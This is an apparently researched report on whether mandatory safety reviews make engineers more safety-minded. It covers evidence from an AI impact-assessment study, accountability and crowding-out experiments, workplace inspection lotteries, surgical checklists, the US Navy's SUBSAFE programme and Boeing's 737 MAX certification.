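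The researchers advertised a study about evaluating machine learning in general and screened out people with a strong interest in responsible AI, to avoid recruiting only enthusiasts. Each of the 29 participants assessed a project of their own using two sections of Microsoft's impact assessment template, one on unfair allocation of resources and opportunities and the other on outputs that stereotype, demean or erase people. Everyone first completed one section without stories. For the other section, the researchers randomly assigned each person either plain or vivid stories.

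| Average per participant | Plain stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first section, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second section, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first section | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in the second section | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second section | 0.31 | 1.38 |

People who read vivid stories spent three times as long on the second section (16.6 minutes) as on the first (5.4 minutes), and twice as long as people who read plain ones (8.3 minutes). The paper's introduction gives the increase as tenfold, which doesn't match the results. The plain group's time rose by 0.8 minutes, from 7.5, and subtracting that rise leaves an effect of 10.4 minutes. Judging from the averages, 13 people read plain stories and 16 read vivid ones. The plain group added four new categories of harm in total, and the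 vivid group added 22.

Before seeing any stories, the people who would later get the vivid ones had spent less time on the first section than the others. Part of their increase could therefore be a return to their normal pace. However, the effect on time remained large after Nahar and colleagues adjusted for each person's time on the first section.

The extra categories are harder to interpret because the software built its vivid stories around a list of harm types that drew on an existing taxonomy, and the researchers used the same taxonomy to count the categories people found. Participants could therefore score well by taking a harm from the story. The researchers also did not assess how likely each listed harm was. The extra time includes reading, and participants could ask for more stories. One participant went through five stories and spent 31 minutes on the section.

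Participants' spoken comments are better evidence that some of them were thinking. One participant, who worked on code generation, said of responsible AI, "I don't really believe in it, to be honest." Without stories, this person spent two minutes on the section and listed no harms. After reading the vivid stories, they first called them implausible, then conceded that a model could favour code written by English speakers. The data scientists at the organisation who had dismissed such concerns may also never have pictured how their own product could hurt someone.

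### Seven people whose employers already required reviews

Seven of the 29 participants worked for companies with compulsory harm assessments and formal reviews. Nahar and colleagues call these participants "followers", because company requirements often shaped their engagement more than their own motivation did.

Three of the seven read plain stories and treated the exercise as another form to fill in. They named superficial harms and routine fixes or left the section blank, and one asked, "Okay, is this the end of it?" The four who read vivid stories did more. One first said that the section on stereotyping did not apply to the system, but added several harms after a story reminded him of his wife's home country. Another realised that human evaluators should be checking the system, which the team had never arranged. Three of these four answered a survey two months later, and each described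 a change at work: recruiting a wider range of people for data collection, adding expert review of data, or tightening the standards for labelling it.

Their companies' reviews had evidently not made all seven look hard for harms without help. But this can't show that reviews generally fail to do so, because the researchers sorted people by their current motivation. If a company's reviews had turned an engineer into an enthusiast, the researchers would have counted her as a champion or excluded her based on the screening survey. The comparison among the seven is more informative. It suggests that people used to routine forms can still respond to a good prompt, though it compares only three people with four.

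The section without stories always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected any comparison with it, though not the comparison between the two kinds of story. Each person took part only once, thinking aloud while a researcher listened, and would probably have taken less care alone.

Nahar and colleagues sent the two-month survey to 25 people, and nine replied. All six who had read vivid stories reported changes in their work, while none of the three who had read plain ones had yet made a specific change. If their answers are true, at least six of the 16 people in the vivid group changed something, which would be impressive for a one-hour exercise. But nobody checked the answers, and the freelancers' accounts of their own password habits show that such answers can be unreliable.

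### When scrutiny improves thinking

A safety review also makes engineers explain themselves to someone. Psychologists have run many experiments on accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgements. Typically, all participants judge the same case, but only some know they will have to explain their judgement afterwards. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that scrutiny can reduce people's biases, leave them unchanged or make them worse.

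The effect depends on whether people know what their audience thinks and whether they have already taken a position. People who know the audience's opinion tend to adopt it, which is easier than working out their own. Those who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons why they were right. People who have not made up their minds and do not know what the audience thinks try to anticipate objections and criticise their own reasoning before anyone else can.

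Lerner and Tetlock found that scrutiny is most likely to have this good effect if people learn about it before they form an opinion. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and judge how people reached their conclusion more than whether it turned out well. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock added that people must respect the audience, and said that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

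If the engineer building the coding assistant knows that her reviewer worries about planted instructions, she will probably write about them thoroughly and give little thought to deleted files. If she has already built the permission system, she will be inclined to explain why it is safe. She is most likely to search widely for hazards if she learns, before designing the system, that a knowledgeable colleague whose concerns she doesn't know will ask how she searched.

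Later research has qualified the advice to judge the process, finding that judging results also has advantages, depending on the task and how long people have to learn. A reviewer can judge results within weeks for ordinary failures such as deleted files, but has to rely on the process for rare catastrophes because there may be no results to judge.

Most of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments, but some comes from workplaces. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising managers, found that accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information. It could also push them towards whatever their own colleagues found acceptable. An agency's research staff would rely on numbers, and its creative staff on empathy and personal judgement. An engineer who sees her product manager every day and a safety reviewer four times a year may likewise write the assessment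 that her product team would approve of. Hall (2015) mentions wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations among the other harms that researchers have linked to accountability.

These experiments measure how people think while they expect to explain themselves, so they are poor evidence of what the same people do a month later on work that nobody will ask about.

### Control and its hidden costs

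Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006) tested for crowding out in a laboratory game, which Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) repeated in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. In their version, one player, the principal, first chooses whether to impose a compulsory transfer of 10 units of experimental money on another player, the agent, or to trust the agent. The agent, who has 120 units, then decides how much to give, and the principal receives two units for every unit given.

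Imposing the minimum helps the principal when the agent is selfish but may hurt when the agent is generous. An agent who would have given nothing now has to give 10, so the principal gains 20. An agent who would have freely given 20 may resent the control and give only the required 10, so the principal loses 20. Falk and Kosfeld found that the losses outweighed the gains, so principals who imposed the minimum received less on average than those who did not.

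The first half of that result has held up better than the second. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer again found hidden costs of control but called their replication unsuccessful. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, then reported four repetitions with 476 people. Some agents gave less when controlled, but the reduction was usually too small to cancel the benefit of the minimum. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an online replication atlas entry, lists the outcome as mixed.

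Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also asked their participants how motivated they would be in various imaginary jobs. The answers resembled those in the original study, although behaviour in the game had not. In a further experiment, 228 people received a flat fee, so generosity in the game cost them nothing, and the hidden costs of control clearly exceeded its benefits. People may therefore react more strongly against control when they have nothing at stake, which is a reason for some caution when engineers tell an interviewer that compulsory reviews have weakened their motivation.

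### What remained after a fine ended

The best-known field experiment on penalties took place in Israeli day-care centres, where a teacher had to stay after closing time when parents came late. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late pick-ups at ten centres. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a small fine for lateness, and dropped it twelve weeks later. The number of late parents roughly doubled after the fine began and did not fall when it ended.

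This is the only experiment here in which researchers imposed a requirement with a penalty, removed it and kept measuring afterward. Results then became worse than they had been before the requirement, as happened with hospital hand-washing after electronic monitoring ended.

The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the teacher's time into something they could buy. Once they saw it that way, cancelling the fine did not bring back the guilt. Gneezy and Rustichini also stress that parents, who could previously only guess how the centre would respond to repeated lateness, learned from the fine that the response would be mild. They still knew this after the fine was removed.

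The second explanation fits safety reviews well, because an engineer who has seen a serious hazard approved with a signature would still remember it after the review ended.

The study covers only ten day-care centres and a small fine, and a larger fine might have deterred parents. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues have since returned to the question with survey experiments in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*. These make it easier to vary the circumstances, but they record what people say they would do, which may poorly predict when they actually collect their children.

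### A paid engineer at a release gate

The password experiments probably transfer best to a company, because the freelancers were doing paid work of a kind that engineers do every day. They suggest that reviewers can have a large effect simply by asking engineers to address a hazard, and a permanent review repeats that request. Whether engineers form lasting habits is therefore less urgent for hazards the company already knows about than for new ones that no review template mentions, since nobody will ask engineers to address those.

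A release gate has almost none of the features that Lerner and Tetlock associate with better thinking. The engineer has already built the model, the company has published or circulated the thresholds, and a launch date is near, so she has strong reasons to defend what she built. A review at the proposal stage comes closer to the right conditions. But after several reviews she will have learned what the reviewer likes to see, and she may start conforming to that instead of thinking the proposal through.

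The control experiments apply less well to safety reviews. In the game, a stranger chose whether to restrict one particular agent, who could easily take it as distrust. A review that applies to every team is less personal, and most engineers expect their employer to check their work. But the game shares an important feature with engineering, which is that the required minimum covers only part of what people can give. When agents in the game gave less, the experimenters could add up everything and see whether control had helped overall. A company sees the completed assessment but not the access rights that an irritated engineer no longer bothers to revoke, so it could easily conclude that the review had done no harm.

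A review works like the day-care fine if a manager can sign a form accepting a known risk and then launch, because a busy team will gladly do the paperwork. If the review instead blocks a dangerous model's release until someone fixes the problem, paperwork alone won't get it launched. Engineers then have a practical reason to find hazards early, however they feel about the review, because a late discovery would delay their own product.

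## Inspections, checklists and safety surveys in other industries

Factories and hospitals have had mandatory safety checks for much longer than AI companies, and researchers have measured how some of those checks affected injuries and deaths. They seldom studied how the checks affected people's attitudes. Injuries can fall without anyone becoming more careful, because a machine guard, for example, also protects careless workers.

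### A lottery for inspections in California

Safety inspectors usually visit firms that have just had an accident or a complaint. These firms have more injuries than others, which can make inspections look useless. Injuries also tend to fall after a bad year even without an inspection, which can make inspections look more effective than they are. California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, avoided both problems between 1996 and 2006 by randomly choosing some firms in dangerous industries to inspect.

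Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 that the agency could have chosen but did not. Injuries fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% at the inspected firms relative to the others. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for costs.

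Levine (2012) told Congress there was evidence that the decline in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. The firms averaged 34 employees and about ten injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Effectiveness of targeted OHS labour inspections* (2012). That is about 3.4 injuries a year at a typical firm, so an inspection prevented roughly one injury every three years.

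The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of relying on the injury logs that employers must keep. Inspectors often find gaps in those logs and order better record-keeping, so a visit can raise the number of recorded injuries while the real number falls. Levine mentions that in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after the federal safety agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. An audit of an AI company could likewise raise the number of hazards logged while the real number falls.

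The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence as moderate. The researchers didn't have the list the inspection agency had used to select firms, so they picked the comparison firms themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. But injury trends in the two groups had been similar before the inspections, which makes serious bias less likely.

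The safety gains in California lasted after the inspector's visit, whereas hand-washing in hospitals fell below its starting level once electronic monitoring stopped. But the hospitals had ended the monitoring, while California's safety rules stayed in force and an inspector could still return. Levine suggests that firms may have fixed the violations, learned something from the inspector or become more aware of safety. Only the last of these resembles becoming more safety-minded, and compensation claims don't show whether a firm became more aware of safety or installed a new machine guard.

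### Smaller effects in other programmes

A randomised trial in the Canadian province of Ontario found no effect of inspections or safety advice on injury claims. According to the Institute for Work & Health, the province assigned 2,153 manufacturing firms with poor injury records to an inspection, to advice from a safety association or to neither. Over the following 21 months, claims fell by 10% to 12% in all three groups.

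But the trial was a weak test. Of the firms assigned to an inspection, 78% received one, and inspectors visited 22% of the other firms for unrelated reasons. If an inspection cut injuries by 9.4%, the difference between the groups would have been only about 5%. Ontario also carried out 30 times as many inspections per worker as California, so its firms may already have made the easy improvements.

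The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery to choose some of the high-injury workplaces it inspected between 2001 and 2010. The California researchers studied 13,251 of these workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that, in the researchers' preplanned analysis, inspections reduced serious injuries by about 4%, a result that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

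In their final paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) put the reduction at 9%, or 2.4 serious injuries per inspection over five years. One reason for the higher figure may be that OSHA soon inspected about a quarter of the workplaces not selected in the lottery, so a simple comparison understates the effect. A rough correction for this raises the 4% only to about 5%, so other choices in the analysis probably matter too. It is safer to rely on the planned result.

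The effect of an inspection also differs greatly between workplaces. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted the largest reduction. This fits the prediction that the same review will have different effects in different organisations.

*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined 12 studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces. The two most recent studies found a reduction of only 11%. Almost all of the variation between the 12 results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so 25% is a poor forecast for any particular programme. Most of the studies were also observational. Schubert and colleagues also describe *Safety interventions for the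 prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), a review which found that enforcing safety laws reduced the odds of an accident by about 5% over three years or more.

Schubert and colleagues also looked at what makes inspections more effective. High penalties improved compliance but low ones did not, which suggests that firms comply because they fear punishment. But one study found that inspectors were more effective when they could explain the changes a firm had to make, as self-determination theory would predict.

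### Whether safety spread to other sites

If an inspection changes how a company's managers think, safety should also improve at sites the inspector never visited. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017) tested this in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, using the same federal lottery. One additional inspection reduced serious injuries at the company's other sites by 2.2% over the next four years, and by 7.7% at those in the same region of the country. The researchers detected no effect on neighbouring firms with different owners.

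This spillover is real, but it may only reflect compliance. OSHA can cite a company for a "repeat" violation, which carries a higher penalty, if another of its sites has broken the same rule in the past three years. For part of the period, a serious violation at one site also moved the company's other sites up the inspection list. A manager who only wanted to avoid fines would therefore have fixed the same fault everywhere. Head office may also have issued a new procedure to all its sites, which would make them safer without changing how their staff think.

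Schubert and colleagues describe a study in which companies that had violated safety rules in one American state later committed fewer violations there but more in other states. If the companies had come to value safety for its own sake, they should have improved in the other states too.

### The surgical checklist

The most famous safety checklist is a 19-item list from the World Health Organization. Surgical teams go through it aloud before, during and after an operation to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the incision. In the first trial, published in 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues compared patients treated before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced the list, and found that deaths fell by almost half.

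Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals before and after they adopted one. It covered more than 100,000 operations from before adoption and a similar number from after.

| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
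|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario, 101 hospitals | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. If the drop in mortality was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months. The data are compatible with a reduction of up to 20% in the odds of death, but not with anything close to a halving.

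The many minor operations in Ontario's figures leave less room for improvement, but they explain little of the gap. Among patients who stayed in hospital, mortality was 1.71% before the checklist, slightly higher than in the first trial, and fell only to 1.58%. Critics also objected that Urbach and colleagues had measured results too early, three to six months after each hospital adopted the checklist, but longer and shorter intervals gave similar results.

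Most of the dispute was about whether surgical teams had used the list. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations, typically by having a nurse record whether the team had completed it. In an editorial published with the study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. The figures also date from 2013, well after the operations that Urbach and colleagues studied, so even if accurate they would be weak evidence that teams used the list in those operations.

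Direct observation elsewhere supports Leape's doubts. Shauna Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital for *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012). The hospital had recorded full compliance with the checklist's 13 items for the period before the first incision, but teams carried out an average of four, and no team carried out all of them. If Ontario's teams behaved similarly, their compliance was largely symbolic, and the checklist's failure to reduce deaths there is weak evidence of what a serious discussion before surgery could achieve.

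The first trial may also have overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements during the same months could have contributed to its results. Urbach and colleagues note that later studies found similar benefits only when hospitals added team training or a much broader safety system. One such system, SURPASS, uses checklists from admission to discharge. Patient Safety Solutions reports that after hospitals introduced it, complications fell from 27.3 to 16.7 per 100 patients and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%.

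Enthusiasm might explain why the early studies had such good results. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes et al., 2017) followed a voluntary programme in South Carolina. The death rate within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, while the other 44 saw no significant change. The two groups had similar trends beforehand. But the 14 hospitals chose to take part and finished the programme, which suggests better management or more committed staff, and they received support that Ontario's mandate did not include.

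Urbach and colleagues also tested whether enthusiasm mattered, assuming that keen hospitals would adopt the checklist before they had to. Early adopters did no better than late ones, but the date of adoption is a crude measure of how surgeons feel about a checklist. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 had provided training or some other special support, so just telling a company to add training to its safety reviews may achieve as little as telling it to add a form.

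### Changing the auditors' incentives in Gujarat

Paid auditors can also produce false records. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, conducted with the state's regulator, to remove this conflict of interest.

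The researchers randomly selected a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check them, and in the second year more accurate auditors earned more. The remaining plants kept the old system, in which auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit although actual emissions were usually higher.

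Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant's emissions met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution. The researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so they can't say how much each change contributed.

Nobody had tried to persuade the auditors to value honesty or the plant managers to care about clean air, and both groups of plants faced the same legal limits on pollution. The simplest explanation is that managers cleaned up because they could no longer count on a favourable report. The experiment didn't measure their attitudes, but it is good evidence that an audit can improve outcomes without first changing them. It also shows why auditor independence matters, since the old audits had met the legal requirement while concealing illegal pollution.

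### Following rules and volunteering help

Psychologists who study workplace safety have measured attitudes and behaviour more directly, mostly with questionnaires. Mark Griffin and Andrew Neal distinguish safety compliance, which is behaviour that rules generally require, such as wearing goggles in a factory, from safety participation, which is often voluntary, such as helping a colleague work more safely. An AI engineer complies when she fills in the impact assessment for a coding assistant she is building, and participates when she warns another team that its product has a flaw she found in her own.

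Safety participation is the closest measure in this research to a safety-minded disposition, because it goes beyond what the rules require. It isn't quite the same, since people may volunteer to impress a manager.

In a 2000 study of Australian manufacturing and mining workers, Griffin and Neal found that participation depended more on motivation, while compliance depended more on knowledge. If that is generally true, a review that only teaches engineers the procedure should improve their compliance more than their participation. In *Workplace Safety* (2009), Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues tested part of this idea by combining the results of many studies. They corrected their correlations for the unreliability of questionnaires.

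| | Correlation with compliance | Correlation with participation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety climate, as each employee sees it | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Safety climate, averaged over a work group | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Leadership | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Safety knowledge | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Knowledge was no more closely related to compliance than to participation, contrary to what Christian and colleagues had expected. They found too few studies to make the same comparison for motivation. Safety climate and leadership were more strongly related to participation than to compliance, but the confidence intervals overlap, so these differences could be due to chance.

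A correlation of 0.59 is large for this kind of research. If safety climate and participation were unrelated, then among the half of a workforce that thinks most highly of the company's safety climate, 50% would score above the median for participation. With a correlation of 0.59, and scores that follow a bell curve, about 70% would. For compliance, with a correlation of 0.48, the figure is about 66%, so the difference between the two correlations is smaller than it looks.

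Among the parts of safety climate, compliance correlated less strongly with employees' views of the company's safety systems (0.27) than with support from supervisors (0.43) or how well colleagues worked together (0.48). These estimates are imprecise, but they give no reason to think that a formal system influences people more than their boss and coworkers do.

*See something, say something*, a more recent paper, combined 49 studies with 50,856 participants and found a similar pattern for speaking up, which is one form of participation. Employees raised safety concerns more often where leaders and colleagues supported safety. That fits the Manchester interviews, in which engineers said that raising concerns would damage their careers.

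### Why the surveys can't settle the question

In the individual-level studies that Christian and colleagues used to examine safety climate, employees self-reported 92% of the measures of behaviour, accidents and injuries. Someone who likes her employer may rate both the company's safety climate and her own conduct highly, which would create a correlation even if neither affected the other. Factory workers may also be no better at describing their own habits than freelance developers, who were often wrong when they claimed to store passwords securely.

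The results for injuries are somewhat reassuring on this point. Across work groups, safety climate correlated at −0.42 with injuries in medical and official records, but at only −0.21 with injuries that employees reported. The stronger correlation can't result from employees reporting both safety climate and injuries, because the injury data came from records. However, participation seldom leaves an official record, so researchers can rarely check it this way.

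It is also unclear whether a better safety climate prevents injuries or injuries worsen the safety climate. *How Is Safety Climate Formed?* (He et al., 2019) calls safety climate a robust predictor of safety outcomes, but in many studies the injuries happened before climate was measured. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus et al., 2010) separated these studies from those that measured climate first. It found that injuries predicted an organisation's later safety climate better than climate predicted later injuries. A worker who has just seen a colleague injured will probably think less of the company's commitment to safety.

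In a 2006 study, Neal and Griffin surveyed Australian hospital staff twice to try to establish the order of events. Motivation later improved among members of work groups that started with a better safety climate, and more motivated people later reported safer behaviour. Accidents then fell in groups whose behaviour had improved. This is stronger evidence than a single survey, but only 135 people took part in the individual analysis, and good managers could have improved all of these things.

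These surveys suggest that people volunteer more where they think their organisation values safety. None of them compares people before and after a new mandate, so they don't show whether compulsory reviews produce that belief.

### What lasts after a review of software

If a reviewer requires the coding assistant to ask customers before it deletes a file, that protects them even if the engineer cares little about safety, just as a machine guard required by a factory inspector protects workers. But software changes much faster than factory machinery. If a colleague rewrites the permission system six months later, the protection will survive only if someone remembers its purpose, an automatic test catches its removal, or another reviewer asks about it. The five-year gains in California are therefore a poor guide to how long the benefits of one AI review would last.

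This gives a company a practical reason to want engineers who look for hazards themselves, even though inspections elsewhere have worked without any proof that they changed attitudes. It also makes completion rates a bad target. An AI company can learn little about its engineers' habits from the fact that teams complete every impact assessment, just as Ontario's hospitals could learn little about their surgeons' habits from checklist completion rates. The company would learn more by having someone sit in on a few assessments and count how many questions the team actually discusses.

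Judging reviews by their outcomes also takes a lot of data. Researchers needed hundreds of firms to detect a 9.4% fall in injuries, even though a typical firm had more than three injuries a year. The checklist's effect on deaths remained uncertain even with data from about 215,000 operations. For rare catastrophes, a company has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how engineers respond to warnings and near misses.

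## Long-running audit regimes in submarines and aircraft manufacture

Most engineers who build submarines or airliners will never see one of their own designs fail catastrophically. But they have worked under compulsory certification for decades, long enough for habits to form and fade. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, has an excellent safety record. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under extensive certification rules too, but two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other.

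### The loss of the *Thresher*

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep-dive test, killing all 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown. Sullivan told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) that at least one pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then caused the reactor to shut down, and ice in the air pipes apparently stopped the crew from emptying the ballast tanks to surface.

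The Navy had received a warning about joints of this kind. The *Thresher* had about 3,000 of them, and a shipyard had recently tested 145 with ultrasound, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. About 14% of those tested were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 were. The submarine went to sea anyway, and the Navy set up SUBSAFE less than two months after it sank.

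### How SUBSAFE works

SUBSAFE aims only to keep water out of the submarine and to make sure the crew can control flooding and return to the surface. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Leveson (2012) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that this narrow scope makes the extra work more practical and more acceptable to the people who have to do it.

Suppose a shipyard replaces a valve that holds back seawater. Planners first specify the job and the standard it must meet. The workers who install the valve record what they did and sign for it, others test it, and someone independent checks the records. The SUBSAFE term for these records is objective quality evidence, which means verifiable statements of fact about quality, based on observations, measurements or tests. If the evidence is missing, the Navy won't certify the submarine, however well the workers did the job.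 It does not accept estimates of the probability of failure as evidence, because usually nobody can verify them.

Three authorities must then agree. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, but may choose only among designs that an independent technical authority has approved. A safety and quality office runs SUBSAFE and checks that the other two comply. According to Sullivan, any of the three can stop certification until they have resolved a problem. Leveson writes that when programme managers complain that the requirements will make them miss their targets, the requirements prevail. NASA (2002) summarised the policy as "no certification, no submarine" after studying SUBSAFE for lessons it could apply to human spaceflight.

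A typical SUBSAFE audit team has 20 to 30 members, about 80% from other SUBSAFE sites and the rest from headquarters. They look for clear violations of written requirements and assess how well staff understand the programme, but do not grade individuals. They take what they learn back to their own sites. Every two years, staff from the field sites can examine headquarters.

Everyone at headquarters who does SUBSAFE work, from apprentices to admirals, attends training each year. They watch a video about the *Thresher* and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and the trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened. Many designers and senior managers also go to sea on a new submarine's trials, so they share some of the risk.

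NASA's team found that a government shipyard in Portsmouth held about 140 meetings a year about problems in non-nuclear work, at which the workers involved explained what had happened. Under an agreement with the union, managers could not use the results to discipline the workers. The shipyard did not punish honest mistakes, but it could punish a worker for failing to report one.

### The loss record

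Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. Leveson counts 15 losses and Sullivan counts 16. In the nearly fifty years from 1963 to when Leveson wrote, the Navy lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarines.

That comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because losses were already becoming rarer. Only three of the 15 losses on Leveson's list happened after 1944, or about one every six years. At that rate, the Navy would have lost about eight more submarines by 2012, so the improvement still looks large. But three losses are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and because one of them prompted the programme, the loss rate just before it was bound to look high.

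The Navy did lose one uncertified submarine, the USS *Scorpion*, with 99 people aboard in 1968. Under Cold War pressure to keep submarines in service, it had shortened the *Scorpion*'s overhaul and deferred the SUBSAFE inspections. Leveson says the most likely cause was a torpedo exploding inside the submarine, and Sullivan testified that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss. The loss is therefore poor evidence that certification saves submarines, but the deferral shows that the Navy was willing to postpone its own requirements to keep submarines in service.

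The USS *San Francisco*'s collision in 2005 is better evidence that the engineering works. The submarine hit an underwater mountain head-on and one crew member died, but the hull did not flood and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

### Whether SUBSAFE changed attitudes

Leveson offers several hypotheses about why SUBSAFE succeeded, many of them about people more than hardware. The yearly training reminds staff of the *Thresher*. Auditors treat safety as a shared goal, and workers who sign for a job feel personally responsible for it. Senior managers refuse to compromise under pressure, and they submit to audits themselves, so staff can see that the requirements apply to everyone.

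Her most direct evidence about individuals is a story from Admiral Walt Cantrell, who took a group of sceptical NASA visitors to a submarine. They picked a crew member at random, a machinist's mate, and asked him about SUBSAFE. He described the programme correctly and explained why people at every level had to comply. His knowledge was impressive, but the story doesn't show what he did when nobody was checking.

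The published accounts also depend heavily on insiders. Sullivan was in charge of SUBSAFE's technical requirements, Leveson thanks Cantrell and two others for their information, and Navy staff reviewed NASA's report for accuracy. In large companies, the people who ran privacy programmes described them more favourably than the engineers did.

Even insiders describe a serious lapse in the mid-1980s. After several incidents involving SUBSAFE components, the Navy asked a group of senior experts to review the programme. Sullivan told Congress that they found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". Staff had begun to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements. Certification was still compulsory at the time, more than twenty years after it began.

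The Navy responded with more scrutiny. It had set up an independent safety office in 1985, and from 1986 it extended audits from individual submarines to shipyards and headquarters. None of this should have been necessary if two decades of certification had taught people to stay careful without outside pressure. SUBSAFE's record since then is better evidence that an organisation can keep renewing careful behaviour than that the behaviour would last without the programme.

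Because the requirement has never lapsed, nobody can observe what staff would do without it. But SUBSAFE is narrow in scope, so researchers could test whether it affects how workers handle other risks. If it had made them generally safety-minded, they should take more care with fire safety, which it does not cover, than similar workers who have never done SUBSAFE work. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

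### Certification by Boeing's own staff

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Since 2009 they have done this under an Organization Designation Authorization. More than 1,000 of them, called unit members, inspect aircraft, approve designs and witness tests. They have to judge Boeing's work as the FAA would, while Boeing decides their pay and promotion.

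The two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved new flight-control software, MCAS, that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities for MCAS. Boeing argued to regulators that a similar system had worked well on a military tanker, but the MAX version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots. Regulators grounded the MAX for well over a year.

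The final report of an investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published in 2020, includes an internal Boeing survey from 2016, when the MAX was going through certification. Of the unit members who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some of them may have kept quiet about serious doubts over a design, and its certificate would not show that.

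### What the expert panel found in 2024

After the crashes, Congress ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture and its use of delegated authority. Outside experts read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, drew on seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. They published their findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

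By then Boeing had a formal safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the company. The FAA had accepted it for the commercial aircraft business in 2020, and the panel agreed that the procedures followed international and American frameworks. Yet many employees could not explain the system's purpose or how it worked. The documents were complicated and kept changing. When Boeing revised its main manual between 2022 and 2023, the only description of the changes was "Major Rewrite". The company counted how many employees completed the training but did not measure what they learned.

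Employees who don't know a safety management system can still care about safety. Some who did not know the official terms could still name everyday tasks that fit them. Many employees also preferred to report safety problems to their own manager instead of using the official channels, which is a good way to speak up. But Boeing did not consistently enter those reports in its safety system, and the panel could not verify that anyone resolved them systematically.

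Employees had several reasons to fear reprisal. A manager who decided an employee's pay and promotion could also end up investigating that employee's safety report. Staff doubted that Speak Up, the company's anonymous reporting channel, was really anonymous. Boeing had separated the unit members from the design engineers and business units in a 2021 reorganisation. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but some remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and whom to furlough first. Some unit members said their managers had begun to treat them differently or had given them new assignments they had not asked for.

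The reorganisation was also incomplete. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, and the written procedures still described the previous structure. When the panel asked for data on whether Boeing's efforts to protect unit members' judgement were working, Boeing provided none. Its executives had little financial reason to find out, since product safety made up only about 4% of their annual bonus for 2022.

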